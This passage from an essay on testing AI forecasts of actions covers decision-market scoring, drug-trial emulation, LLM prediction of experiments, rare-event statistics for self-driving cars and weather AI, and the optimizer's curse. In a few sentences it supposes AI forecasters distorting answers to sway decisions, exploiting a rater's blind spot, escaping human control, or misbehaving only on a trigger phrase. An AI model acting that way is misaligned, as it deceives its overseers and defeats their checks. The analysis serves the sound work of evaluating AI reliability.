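Randomising may be acceptable for ordinary business decisions, and companies already run randomised tests of web pages and prices. It is not acceptable when an option might kill everyone, since even a 0.1% chance of taking that option is far too high. The promise to randomise would also be hard to believe. Chen and colleagues concede that a decision maker may not be credible when she says she might take an option she has just learned is bad.

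They suggest asking for a recommendation instead of forecasts. If a single expert receives a share of the profit, he does best by naming the option he expects to be most profitable, and the decision maker can choose it without randomising. However, this leaves her without tested forecasts for the options she rejects, and it gives the expert a stake in the outcome, as Boeken and colleagues' first repair does.

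Another way to avoid random choices is to score forecasts against something the decision maker will see whichever option she chooses. In the simplest design in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023), she has some private evidence about the options, such as a rough test of two products. Experts predict what her evidence shows, and she scores them on that. Their scores no longer depend on her choice, so she can always take the best option. But the experts earn nothing for knowledge that doesn't help them predict her evidence. If an AI foresees a side effect that her test could never reveal, this method gives the AI no reason to mention it.

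These results all assume that forecasters care only about their scores. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) drops this assumption. In its example, a mayor uses a weather forecast to decide whether to hold a ceremony in a park or a banquet hall, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. If the mayor knows exactly how much each decision is worth to the forecaster, she can pay him enough to make honesty his best policy. If she knows it only roughly, she can't guarantee honesty but can limit how much he gains by lying. She needs at least some bound on his interests, and we may not have one for an AI with unknown goals.

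These incentives matter only if a forecaster would distort its answers to improve its score or influence the decision. Even if a model wouldn't do this, people can't score its forecasts for options that nobody has tried.

### Borrowing randomised trials

People have already tested many actions in randomised experiments. Medical researchers, for example, run thousands of trials, and anyone can check a forecast against the results without exposing another patient to the treatment. Researchers can also use these results to measure how well observational data predict the effects of actions.

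The largest project of this kind is RCT-DUPLICATE, which the US Food and Drug Administration funded. As Wang and Schneeweiss, in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, explain, the researchers tried to reproduce the results of 32 drug trials from the records of American health insurers. For each trial they took these steps:

1. They translated the trial's rules into the terms of the records, including who could join, which drugs it compared and which outcome it counted.
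2. They matched patients who had started one drug with similar patients who had started the other, using more than 100 characteristics.
3. They registered their plan publicly before they compared the outcomes of the two groups.
4. They ran the analysis and compared its result with the trial's.

Most of the results are hazard ratios, which divide the rate of bad events on one treatment by the rate on the other. A ratio of 0.80 means that the rate was 20% lower on the new treatment. Four of the comparisons show how much the matching helped, and where it failed:

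| Trial | Condition | Records before matching | Records after matching | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | Diabetes | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| HORIZON-PFT | Osteoporosis | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| PARADIGM-HF | Heart failure | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| IMPACT | Lung disease | 1.22 | 1.13 | 0.85 |

A model that simply predicted the insurers' records would have overestimated the benefit of the diabetes drug and predicted slight harm from the osteoporosis drug. Matching corrected most of both errors, but it left the heart failure drug looking useless and made an effective treatment for lung disease look harmful.

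Across all the trials, the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. In 75% of the trials, chance could explain the difference between the two results. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design the researchers had been able to copy closely, and 0.53 for the other 16. However, they devised this split after the main study, and they had picked all the trials because the records seemed suitable.

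Later work found weaker agreement on average but confirms that close copying matters. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collected 106 such comparisons from 49 studies. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 closest copies. Average agreement can also hide large individual differences. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* examined 29 reviews of ordinary observational studies, which mostly did not set out to copy a trial. These studies agreed well with trials on average, but 43% of the individual comparisons differed by an extreme amount.

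Results from patient records can disagree with trials because of hidden differences between patients, but also because the two sometimes measure different things. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* reanalysed the RCT-DUPLICATE trials and traced much of the variation to features of their design. In some trials, treatment began in hospital, where insurers' records don't show which drugs patients received. Others required patients to give up their existing medicine when they joined, which seldom happens in ordinary care. Still others tested drugs that take a long time to work, which people outside trials often stop taking too early.

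### Predictions made before the trial ended

The RCT-DUPLICATE team also predicted the results of seven trials that were still running. Six have since reported, according to the Duke-Margolis Institute's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026). The last column shows the gap between trial and prediction divided by its statistical uncertainty. A value beyond about 2 in either direction is hard to explain by chance.

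| Trial | Prediction from records | Trial result | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.1 |
| PRONOUNCE | 1.35 | 1.28 | −0.1 |
| CAROLINA | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.7 |
| SEPRA | 1.30 | 1.16 | −0.8 |
| COBRRA-VTE | 0.67 | 0.44 | −2.1 |
| GRADE | 1.01 | 0.79 | −2.6 |

The best result is for SOUL, a trial of semaglutide tablets in people with diabetes. The unmatched records gave a ratio of 0.54, which suggested a large benefit, and the adjustment reduced this to almost exactly the modest benefit that the trial found. PRONOUNCE is much weaker evidence because nearly any sensible prediction would have agreed with it. The trial stopped early, with so few events that its result was compatible with any ratio from 0.59 to 2.79. The prediction for COBRRA-VTE had the right direction but understated the effect, and the one for GRADE missed a real difference between treatments.

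These are live forecasts of interventions, and they add no exposure because the trials would have happened anyway. Six results are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that people can test a method for predicting the effects of actions without acting themselves.

The same team now wants to use such tests to justify predictions about treatments that no trial has covered. The researchers first compare the records with a finished trial, for example of a blood thinner after hip replacement. If the results agree well enough, they apply the same analysis to a related question, such as the same drug after knee replacement. They then adjust the answer, assuming that the records are wrong by a similar amount in both cases. The team calls this an "untestable assumption" on one of its slides. The assumption is reasonable for hips and knees, but weaker when the patients and the comparison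 drug both change.

Anyone who trusts an AI's forecast about an untried plan because of the AI's record on other plans makes the same kind of assumption. The more the untried plan differs from every plan in that record, the less the record supports the forecast.

### Can AI predict experiments?

Language models can also predict the results of experiments without any patient records. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 70 survey experiments in which researchers had shown different messages or scenarios to random groups of Americans. The experiments had about 105,000 participants and measured 476 effects. The team asked GPT-4 to answer the questions in the role of many different Americans, then predicted each effect by comparing the simulated groups. The correlation between predicted and actual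 effects was 0.85, at least as high as that of human forecasters.

The correlation was 0.90 for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so leakage of published results is an unlikely explanation. This is good evidence that a language model can predict the effects of some interventions it has never read about.

Predicted effects can correlate highly with real ones and still be the wrong size. If every predicted effect were twice the real one, the correlation would still be 1, and GPT-4 did tend to overestimate effects. The experiments also measured what people said in a survey minutes after reading something, which is little evidence of what a law or a new technology would do over several years.

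Biologists can raise or lower the activity of chosen genes in cells and measure how thousands of other genes respond. A model that predicted these responses could save much laboratory work. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models, five of which had first been trained on large collections of single-cell data.

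One test used an experiment that had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. Seven models were trained on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half. All seven had larger errors than a baseline that added the effects of the two single genes. If activating one gene raises some measurement by 2 units and activating another raises it by 3, this baseline predicts that activating both will raise it by 5. For genes whose activation or silencing was not in the training data, no model consistently beat predicting the average response in the training data for every gene.

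Without the simple competitors, the models might have looked impressive, because most genes respond little to most changes and an uninformative forecast is often nearly right. These results don't contradict GPT-4's. People have written far more about how people react to messages than about what happens when two particular genes become more active together. Skill at predicting one kind of intervention is therefore poor evidence of skill at another. Both studies tested models that are now old, so they are more useful as examples of how to run such a test than as evidence of what current systems can do.

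### Conditional and causal forecasts

Most questions in politics and economics have no randomised trial to borrow. Forecasters can still make conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. People can score these whenever the condition comes true.

AI systems that do well on ordinary questions may do worse on conditional ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this around late 2025 and found that the AI systems of the time were significantly worse at conditional questions, which they seemed not to fully understand. Researchers at the institute expect gradual improvement. They think AI is still behind the best superforecasters on these questions, but would not guess whether it beats the average smart person. They are preparing a new test.

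Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show what an action would cause. Voters might elect the Democrats because the economy is already weak, and it might stay weak after the election. The forecast "If the Democrats win, the economy will probably be weak" would then be true and score well, even though electing them did no harm. The hospital example has the same problem, with doctors making the choice instead of voters.

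The institute's researchers suggest building a causal forecast from many conditional ones. An AI could estimate the state of the economy for every combination of ten yes-or-no factors, such as whether the country is at war and whether the economy was already weak. There are 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human forecaster but manageable for a machine. Comparing combinations that differ only in who won would then isolate the election's effect. At least one company already does something like this, but Astral Codex Ten's writer knows of no study of how well it works.

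The method depends on choosing the right factors. If it leaves out one that influences both the vote and the economy, the answer will be biased. Including too many can also bias it. If the winners affect the economy mainly by raising taxes, a comparison that holds taxes constant hides most of their effect. Nobody can score the result, because only one party wins each election and nobody observes the economy the other would have produced.

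To get round this, the institute uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. Researchers can save a game, change one decision, and play on from the same point as often as they like. They can then count how often each outcome follows each decision, and use those frequencies to score ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts of the same game. Under the four levels of exposure, this is a substitute experiment, since any harm occurs only in the simulation.

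Freeciv is much simpler than the real world, so a good score there would not show that an AI can predict the effects of a tax reform. The researchers hope only that the loss in an AI's accuracy as it moves from ordinary to conditional and then to causal questions will be similar in the game and the real world. Even that is uncertain, because the game has fixed rules that a model can learn from its documentation, while economists still disagree about how an economy works.

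### The best-looking plan

People will ask an AI for the best plan, and its rating of that plan is likely to be too high even if its predictions about plans are right on average.

Imagine that the AI rates 1,000 plans that are all worthless, with a true value of 0. Each rating contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1, so about 95% of the ratings fall between −2 and 2. The errors average out to zero, and a test on randomly chosen plans would find no bias. But the highest of the 1,000 ratings will be about 3.2, and whoever picks that plan gets nothing. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It gets worse as the search gets wider:

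| Number of worthless plans rated | Expected rating of the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

This matters for Yudkowsky's argument, in which the AI is useful because it searches through options people would never consider. Searching more widely also makes the AI more likely to find a plan whose rating is wrong.

The standard correction moves each rating towards the average value of all plans. If that average is m, the true values have standard deviation τ, and the errors have standard deviation σ, the corrected estimate is

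m + (rating − m) × τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²).

When all plans are equally worthless, τ is 0 and the corrected estimate is 0 whatever the rating. If real differences between plans are as large as the errors, the correction halves the distance from the average. The highest-rated of 1,000 such plans would have a rating of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3, so the search would still have found a good plan.

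The correction can also change which plan ranks first. Suppose m is 0 and τ is 1. A novel plan has a rating of 3 with an error of standard deviation 2, and a familiar plan has a rating of 2 with an error of standard deviation 0.5. The corrected estimates are 0.6 for the novel plan and 1.6 for the familiar one, so the familiar plan is the better choice.

To use the formula, people need to know how large the errors are, which they can learn only from plans whose results they have seen. They must also assume that the errors on new plans are of the same kind. The formula works if both the true values and the errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. If a few plans have ratings with enormous errors, those plans will tend to rank highest, and the formula will correct their ratings far too little.

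It also assumes that errors are random. An AI that learns which plans get high ratings may learn to exploit a particular blind spot in the person or system rating them, and the size of past errors is then a poor guide to the size of the next one.

Testing the winning plan again on new evidence avoids most of these problems. Metaculus took the same precaution when it picked its best bots on one set of questions and scored them on another. If the errors in the new evidence are independent of those in the first test, a worthless plan will on average get a second rating of 0, however high its first rating was. Asking the same AI again doesn't provide this independence, because it is likely to repeat its mistake. A small trial can serve as the second test if the plan works the same way on a small scale and a failure there would be harmless.

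## Rare events: failure counts, record extremes and accelerated simulation

Many of the predictions that matter most for safety are about events that happen in at most one in 10,000 cases, such as a fatal error by a self-driving car. A model can make thousands of correct forecasts before one of these events occurs, so a long record without mistakes may provide little evidence about them.

### What a clean record proves

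Suppose an AI predicts, for each of n actions, that the action will cause no accident, and it is right every time. If each action really has a chance p of causing an accident, and the cases are independent, the chance of getting through all n without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

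Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 cases without an accident, the accident rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million accident-free cases, or 4.7 million cases if one accident occurs.

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but we can't establish that from the count alone. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and that future cases will resemble them. A million forecasts about a single week could all fail for the same reason, so they provide much less evidence than a million forecasts spread over many years.

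### Driving to a death rate

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

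Measuring the death rate takes much longer than putting an upper limit on it. If x people die, the 95% margin of error in the count is about ±1.96√x, so an estimate within 20% requires 1.96/√x = 0.2, or about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take 400 years.

Fleets have since grown. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure, but their figure applies only if nobody has died. Any death raises the distance needed:

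| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 deaths per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Waymo's safety page combines deaths with serious injuries. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the company hasn't yet driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. At the national human rate, about three people would have died over the distance Waymo has driven. That rate is an imperfect standard because it includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo compares itself with human drivers on city streets.

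Waymo's mileage is enough to support a claim about serious injuries, which are more common than deaths. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. This implies about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. With three observed, the 95% upper bound on the expected number is 7.8, or 13% of the human figure, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Errors in the human benchmark could matter more, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a reduction. It examined about 50 million Waymo miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

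Waymo collected this evidence in full use, the highest level of exposure, with passengers in the cars and pedestrians around them. Hiding a forecast makes it safer to test but doesn't reduce the number of cases needed.

### Aircraft software

Engineers met the same problem much earlier with aircraft control software. A typical requirement is that a flight-critical system have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Showing this would take three billion failure-free flights by the 3/n rule, or about 3.4 million years of flying. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concludes that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at this level. It also finds that models that project a program's future failure rate from its improvement during testing still require an excessive amount of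 testing.

Having separate teams write two versions of a program can reduce the testing needed to support a very low failure rate, but only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli identify independence as the key assumption of this approach. If each version fails once in 100,000 flights and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in ten billion. About 300,000 tests of each version without a failure would support the individual rate, but confirming the joint rate by counting joint failures would take some 30 billion tests. Anyone who asks several AI systems whether a plan is safe and multiplies their error rates relies on the same assumption.

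### What an average score hides

The Brier scoring rule barely penalizes a forecaster for treating a rare event as impossible. Suppose a disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. A forecaster who always gives it a probability of zero has an expected Brier score only (0.0001 − 0)² = 0.00000001 worse than one who gives the exact probability.

The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is again better. A forecaster who gave 50% to an event that happened scores 0.69, one who gave it 1% scores 4.6, and one who gave it zero scores infinity. The table compares how much different forecasts lose, on average, relative to the exact one:

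| Forecast for an event with a 1 in 10,000 chance | Expected loss, Brier score | Expected loss, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00000001 | Infinite |
| 1 in a million | 0.0000000098 | 0.00036 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.000098 | 0.0095 |

Suppose a disaster's true probability is 1 in 10,000. The expected Brier penalty, beyond what a forecast of the true probability would receive, is nearly 10,000 times as large for a forecast of 1% as for a forecast of zero. That ranking makes sense if the aim is to keep average errors small, but not if one missed disaster does more harm than many false alarms. The logarithmic score gives a forecast of zero an infinite penalty if the disaster happens. On average, it still penalizes a forecast of 1 in a million less than one of 1 in 100, although both are wrong by a factor of 100.

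Neither rule penalizes a forecaster for understating the risk until the disaster happens. There is a 90% chance that it never happens in 1,000 cases, and the forecaster who said zero then scores better than the exact forecaster under both rules. It would take about 160,000 cases, including about 16 disasters, to show reliably with the Brier score that the exact forecaster is better.

### Storms missing from the training data

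Weather is the best field for testing how AI models handle extremes, because forecasters get new outcomes every day and have decades of records. AI weather models learn from past weather, whereas conventional models use the equations of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether such a model can forecast a storm stronger than any it has seen. They call an event a gray swan if it is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. Since they couldn't wait for one, they created the situation by deleting data:

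1. They trained one version of the AI model FourCastNet on all the weather from 1979 to 2015.
2. They trained a second version without any moment at which air pressure at sea level fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) somewhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-point scale.
3. They trained a third version on a dataset of the same reduced size, but deleted other moments at random and kept the strong storms.
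4. They tested all three on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below about 970 hPa.

The first and third versions forecast the strengthening of these storms fairly well, though the storms they forecast were somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. When the researchers started it from a storm that was already stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. Nothing in its forecasts indicated that they were unreliable, so anyone relying on them would have prepared for a moderate storm.

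The three versions were about equally good at predicting ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the strongest storms, so an average score would not have revealed that one of them failed on the most dangerous storms. The experiment exposed this failure using only old data, the lowest level of exposure. Sun and colleagues tested only one AI model, so their expectation that others would fail in the same way is a conjecture.

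### The dispute over record-breaking weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with HRES, the leading physics-based model, which the European weather centre ECMWF runs. A record was any value beyond the 1979 to 2017 extremes for that place and calendar month. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Overall, most of the AI models beat HRES on temperature and all of them beat it on wind, but HRES had smaller errors on the records at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. They also tended to miss the same records, which is a reason not to treat agreement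 among AI models as independent confirmation.

This comparison looked mainly at cases in which a record occurred. Such a test never penalises false alarms, so a model can do better by forecasting extremes more often, whether or not they are likely. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhongwei Zhang, who led the first study, is also a co-author of a reassessment. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted misses and false alarms separately. Their results for heat records in 2022 were:

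| Model | Share of records missed | Share of record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |

HRES performs better if only the observed records count. The AI models perform better at longer forecast lengths under a score that can penalise false alarms three times as heavily as misses. When Biegert and colleagues corrected each model's tendency to forecast too many or too few extremes, they found that the models contained similar amounts of information. The choice of score may not explain all of the difference, since Zhang and colleagues had also found that HRES raised fewer false alarms than GraphCast while catching the same share of records. But much of the dispute is about whether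 a missed heatwave is worse than a false alarm, and only the people who use the forecasts can decide that.

The AI models in both studies give a single forecast. Developers train them to minimise average error, which pushes the forecast away from extremes. Newer AI models produce dozens of forecasts, and the share that contain an event serves as its probability. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these models with ECMWF's set of 50 physics-based forecasts for 2022. Three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 had a Brier score for heat records 24% better than the physics-based set, and the second AI model's was 21% better. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than every physics-based forecast, while 9% to 17% were hotter than every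 WeatherNext 2 forecast.

The result depends partly on which weather data the forecasts are scored against. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contained 622,799 and 795,818 heat records but agreed on only 317,268. The AI models clearly led when scored against the second reconstruction. Against the first, they did worse than the physics-based forecasts on some measures at some times of day. Against data from 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 was ahead by 10% or 19%, depending on the time of day. The evidence favours the newer AI models on heat records, but the 24% margin is uncertain.

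These records are also less rare than they sound. Wessel and colleagues defined a record separately for each place, month and hour, so a reading had to beat only about 1,200 earlier ones. About one reading in 1,200 would do that even in a stable climate. Neighbouring places often break their records in the same heatwave, so there are far fewer independent events than records. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out a weakness in extrapolating beyond the training data.

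AI forecasts of tropical cyclones have also improved, but unevenly. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that WeatherNext 2 predicted the location of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, but still tended to underestimate peak winds. Developers overcame this weakness in a related system, WeatherNext Cyclones, by training it on a dedicated cyclone database as well as general weather data. According to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, it forecasts storm strength better than HAFS, a specialised regional model, and has run live since June 2025.

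### Borrowing from similar events

Events that are rare in one place may be common enough across many places for a model to learn from. In April 2024, a storm brought 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai. The highest figure for that area in the training data of three AI models was 33 millimetres. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of the models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. The third, FuXi, predicted the timing correctly but forecast less than 33 millimetres.

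Sun and colleagues found no evidence that the two successes were extrapolation, although they look like it. The training data included storms with the same structure that had brought as much rain or more to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. The experiments suggest that the models applied what they had learned from those storms to Dubai, which the researchers call translocation.

Their earlier cyclone experiment gives more direct evidence. When they removed strong cyclones only from the western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic, FourCastNet could still forecast many of the strongest storms there, though usually less well than with full data. The version trained without any strong tropical cyclones was still trained on plenty of storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but they didn't help. Those storms draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air,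 whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from heat released by condensing water. Pooling worked for storms with the same cause, but not for storms that only had similarly low pressure.

The same condition applies to pooling failure counts. Suppose a system works without a failure in 300 cases at each of ten hospitals. The 3,000 cases give an upper bound of 0.1% on the average failure rate across the hospitals, but the rate at one hospital could still be 1% if it were zero at the other nine. Performance can differ widely between places. In the insurance institute's study, Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 4% above it in Austin, although the Austin sample was small.

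### Extending the curve

Extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics, estimates the chance of events more extreme than any on record from the most extreme ones that are. Under fairly general conditions, the amount x by which a quantity X exceeds a high threshold u approximately follows

P(X > u + x, given X > u) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the typical size of an excess, and ξ determines how quickly larger excesses become rare. If ξ is negative, X has a maximum. If ξ is positive, very large values remain possible. As ξ approaches zero, the formula approaches e^(−x/σ).

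Suppose a river rises above its flood mark about once a year, and σ is half a metre. The height above the mark that only one flood in 1,000 exceeds depends heavily on ξ:

| ξ | Height above the flood mark |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.9 metres |
| 0 | 3.5 metres |
| 0.2 | 7.5 metres |

With 50 floods on record, the standard error of ξ is about 0.14, so an estimate of zero can't rule out either of the other values. An engineer would not know whether to build the wall two metres high or more than seven. The calculation also assumes that the largest floods have the same cause as the smaller ones. If heavy rain caused all 50 and a dam upstream is cracked, the records contain no information about the flood that will follow when the dam breaks.

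Jones, Tong and colleagues apply this theory to chatbots in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A model may behave well on every query in a test and still give somebody dangerous instructions once it answers billions of queries. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model would misbehave, rather than recording only whether it does. They can calculate the probability of a specific harmful answer from the model's output probabilities, even if that answer would almost never appear. They then extrapolate from the test queries with the highest probabilities of misbehavior to estimate the risk over many more queries.

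The method implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm of the highest probability by about the same factor. In the following invented example, that factor is 0.75:

| Number of queries | Highest chance of a harmful answer to any of them |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 (tested) | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 2,400 |
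| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 340 |

Jones and colleagues found that their method could forecast several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with making dangerous chemicals, for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. A tester who only counted harmful answers would probably have seen none in 10,000 queries and could have said little about the next million.

This improves on counting failures, but it requires the later queries to be of the same kind as the tested ones. Users who deliberately search for a query that causes a failure will find one sooner than the curve predicts. And if a model misbehaves only when it reads a particular phrase, its answers to queries without that phrase may not reveal the danger.

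### Making rare events common in a simulation

Testers can also use importance sampling, which means simulating rare events far more often than they occur and then correcting for the higher frequency. If a situation x has probability f(x) in reality and g(x) in the simulation, each failure in that situation counts as f(x)/g(x) of a failure.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one of every 100,000 encounters, and a self-driving car then crashes 10% of the time. The true crash rate is one in a million encounters. In the simulation, drivers cut in half of the time, so 1,000 encounters produce about 50 crashes. Each counts as 0.00001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.00002 of a crash, and the estimated rate is

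50 × 0.00002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.000001.

This is correct, and reaching 50 crashes without the exaggeration would have taken 50 million encounters.

Real traffic is harder, because a crash may depend on what several drivers do over many seconds. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, used records of ordinary driving to train simulated drivers that behave normally most of the time but make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments. They then ran a real self-driving car on test tracks among these simulated vehicles. The method was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic, and the car's mistakes did not endanger other road users.

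The correction is accurate only if the real-world probabilities it uses are accurate. If drivers actually cut in once in 20,000 encounters, the true crash rate in the example is five times the estimate, and running more simulations will make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. The simulation must also include every important cause of failure. If the car also hits overturned lorries once in every 500,000 encounters, and the simulation omits them, the true crash rate is three in a million instead of one.

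Climate scientists use a related method, repeatedly copying the simulations that are heading towards an extreme and dropping the others. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines this with a fast AI imitation of a climate model. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) instead searches directly for a disaster. It starts from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and looks for small changes to the initial weather that would send the storm towards the United States. The search found a storm with a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the East Coast in 2012, but with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. Such a storm can help emergency planners, but the search doesn't show how likely it is, or whether it is possible outside the model, which may be wrong about kinds of storm that nobody has observed.

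### Causes that are missing from the data

Knowledge of how something works can sometimes replace missing examples. The equations in a physics-based weather model such as HRES still apply to a storm stronger than any on record. This is probably why HRES's errors grew much less than the AI models' errors as events exceeded previous records by larger margins. A good AI forecast is not evidence that the model has learned physical laws. Even when Sun and colleagues trained FourCastNet on every storm, its forecasts broke a basic balance between wind and pressure within about 200 kilometres of a storm's centre.

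Nobody has comparable equations for how a society responds to a new technology, or for how an AI behaves when it first has the chance to escape human control. Researchers can still copy the cyclone experiment by removing one known cause of failure from a model's training data and checking whether the model predicts failures from that cause. If it doesn't, they have learned not to trust it on unfamiliar causes. A success is weaker evidence, because researchers can only remove causes they already know about. The disaster Yudkowsky fears would be the first of its kind, and might not come from one of those known causes.

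## Predictions decades ahead: archived forecasts and models trained on old text

A live forecast is useful for testing an AI only if the outcome is known before people have to rely on the AI. Suppose a city asks an AI in 2026 whether a proposed sea wall would still be high enough in 2051. The city can store the answer and score it 25 years later, but by then it will already have decided whether to build the wall.

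Long-range forecasters also get very little practice. Someone who waits for each result before trying again can complete only two 25-year forecasts in a fifty-year career. Forecasting hundreds of questions at once helps less than it seems to, because a single war or invention can settle many of them together. Sempere adds in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that practice on short-term questions may teach the wrong habits. For example, "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for forecasts a month ahead but may be a bad one for forecasts 25 years ahead.

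Researchers who don't want to wait can either score old forecasts whose dates have passed or train a model only on old text and ask it to predict events that have since happened.

### Old forecasts that nobody can score

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. It looked for studies of old forecasts and commissioned a new study, but found it could learn little from any of them.

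Many of the forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate a reliable forecast is. Others were precise but hard to check. Whether a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000 was right depends on what counts as a city, and the study found population figures only for other years.

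Even clear forecasts rarely came with a probability. A 1972 forecast put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the true figure was about 370. To judge it, a reader would need to know how confident the forecaster was and how close a simple extension of the trend would have come. The old forecasting exercises seldom recorded either. Most also had no plan to check the results, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful.

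An AI system could avoid all these faults. In an afternoon, it could give probabilities for thousands of precisely worded questions about 2051, and researchers could store them next to a simple baseline's answers. That archive would be far better than any from the 1960s, but nobody could use most of it until the middle of the century.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The best exception comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose later research identified the superforecasters. He collected long-range forecasts in 1988 and 1997. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored them after the last came due in 2022.

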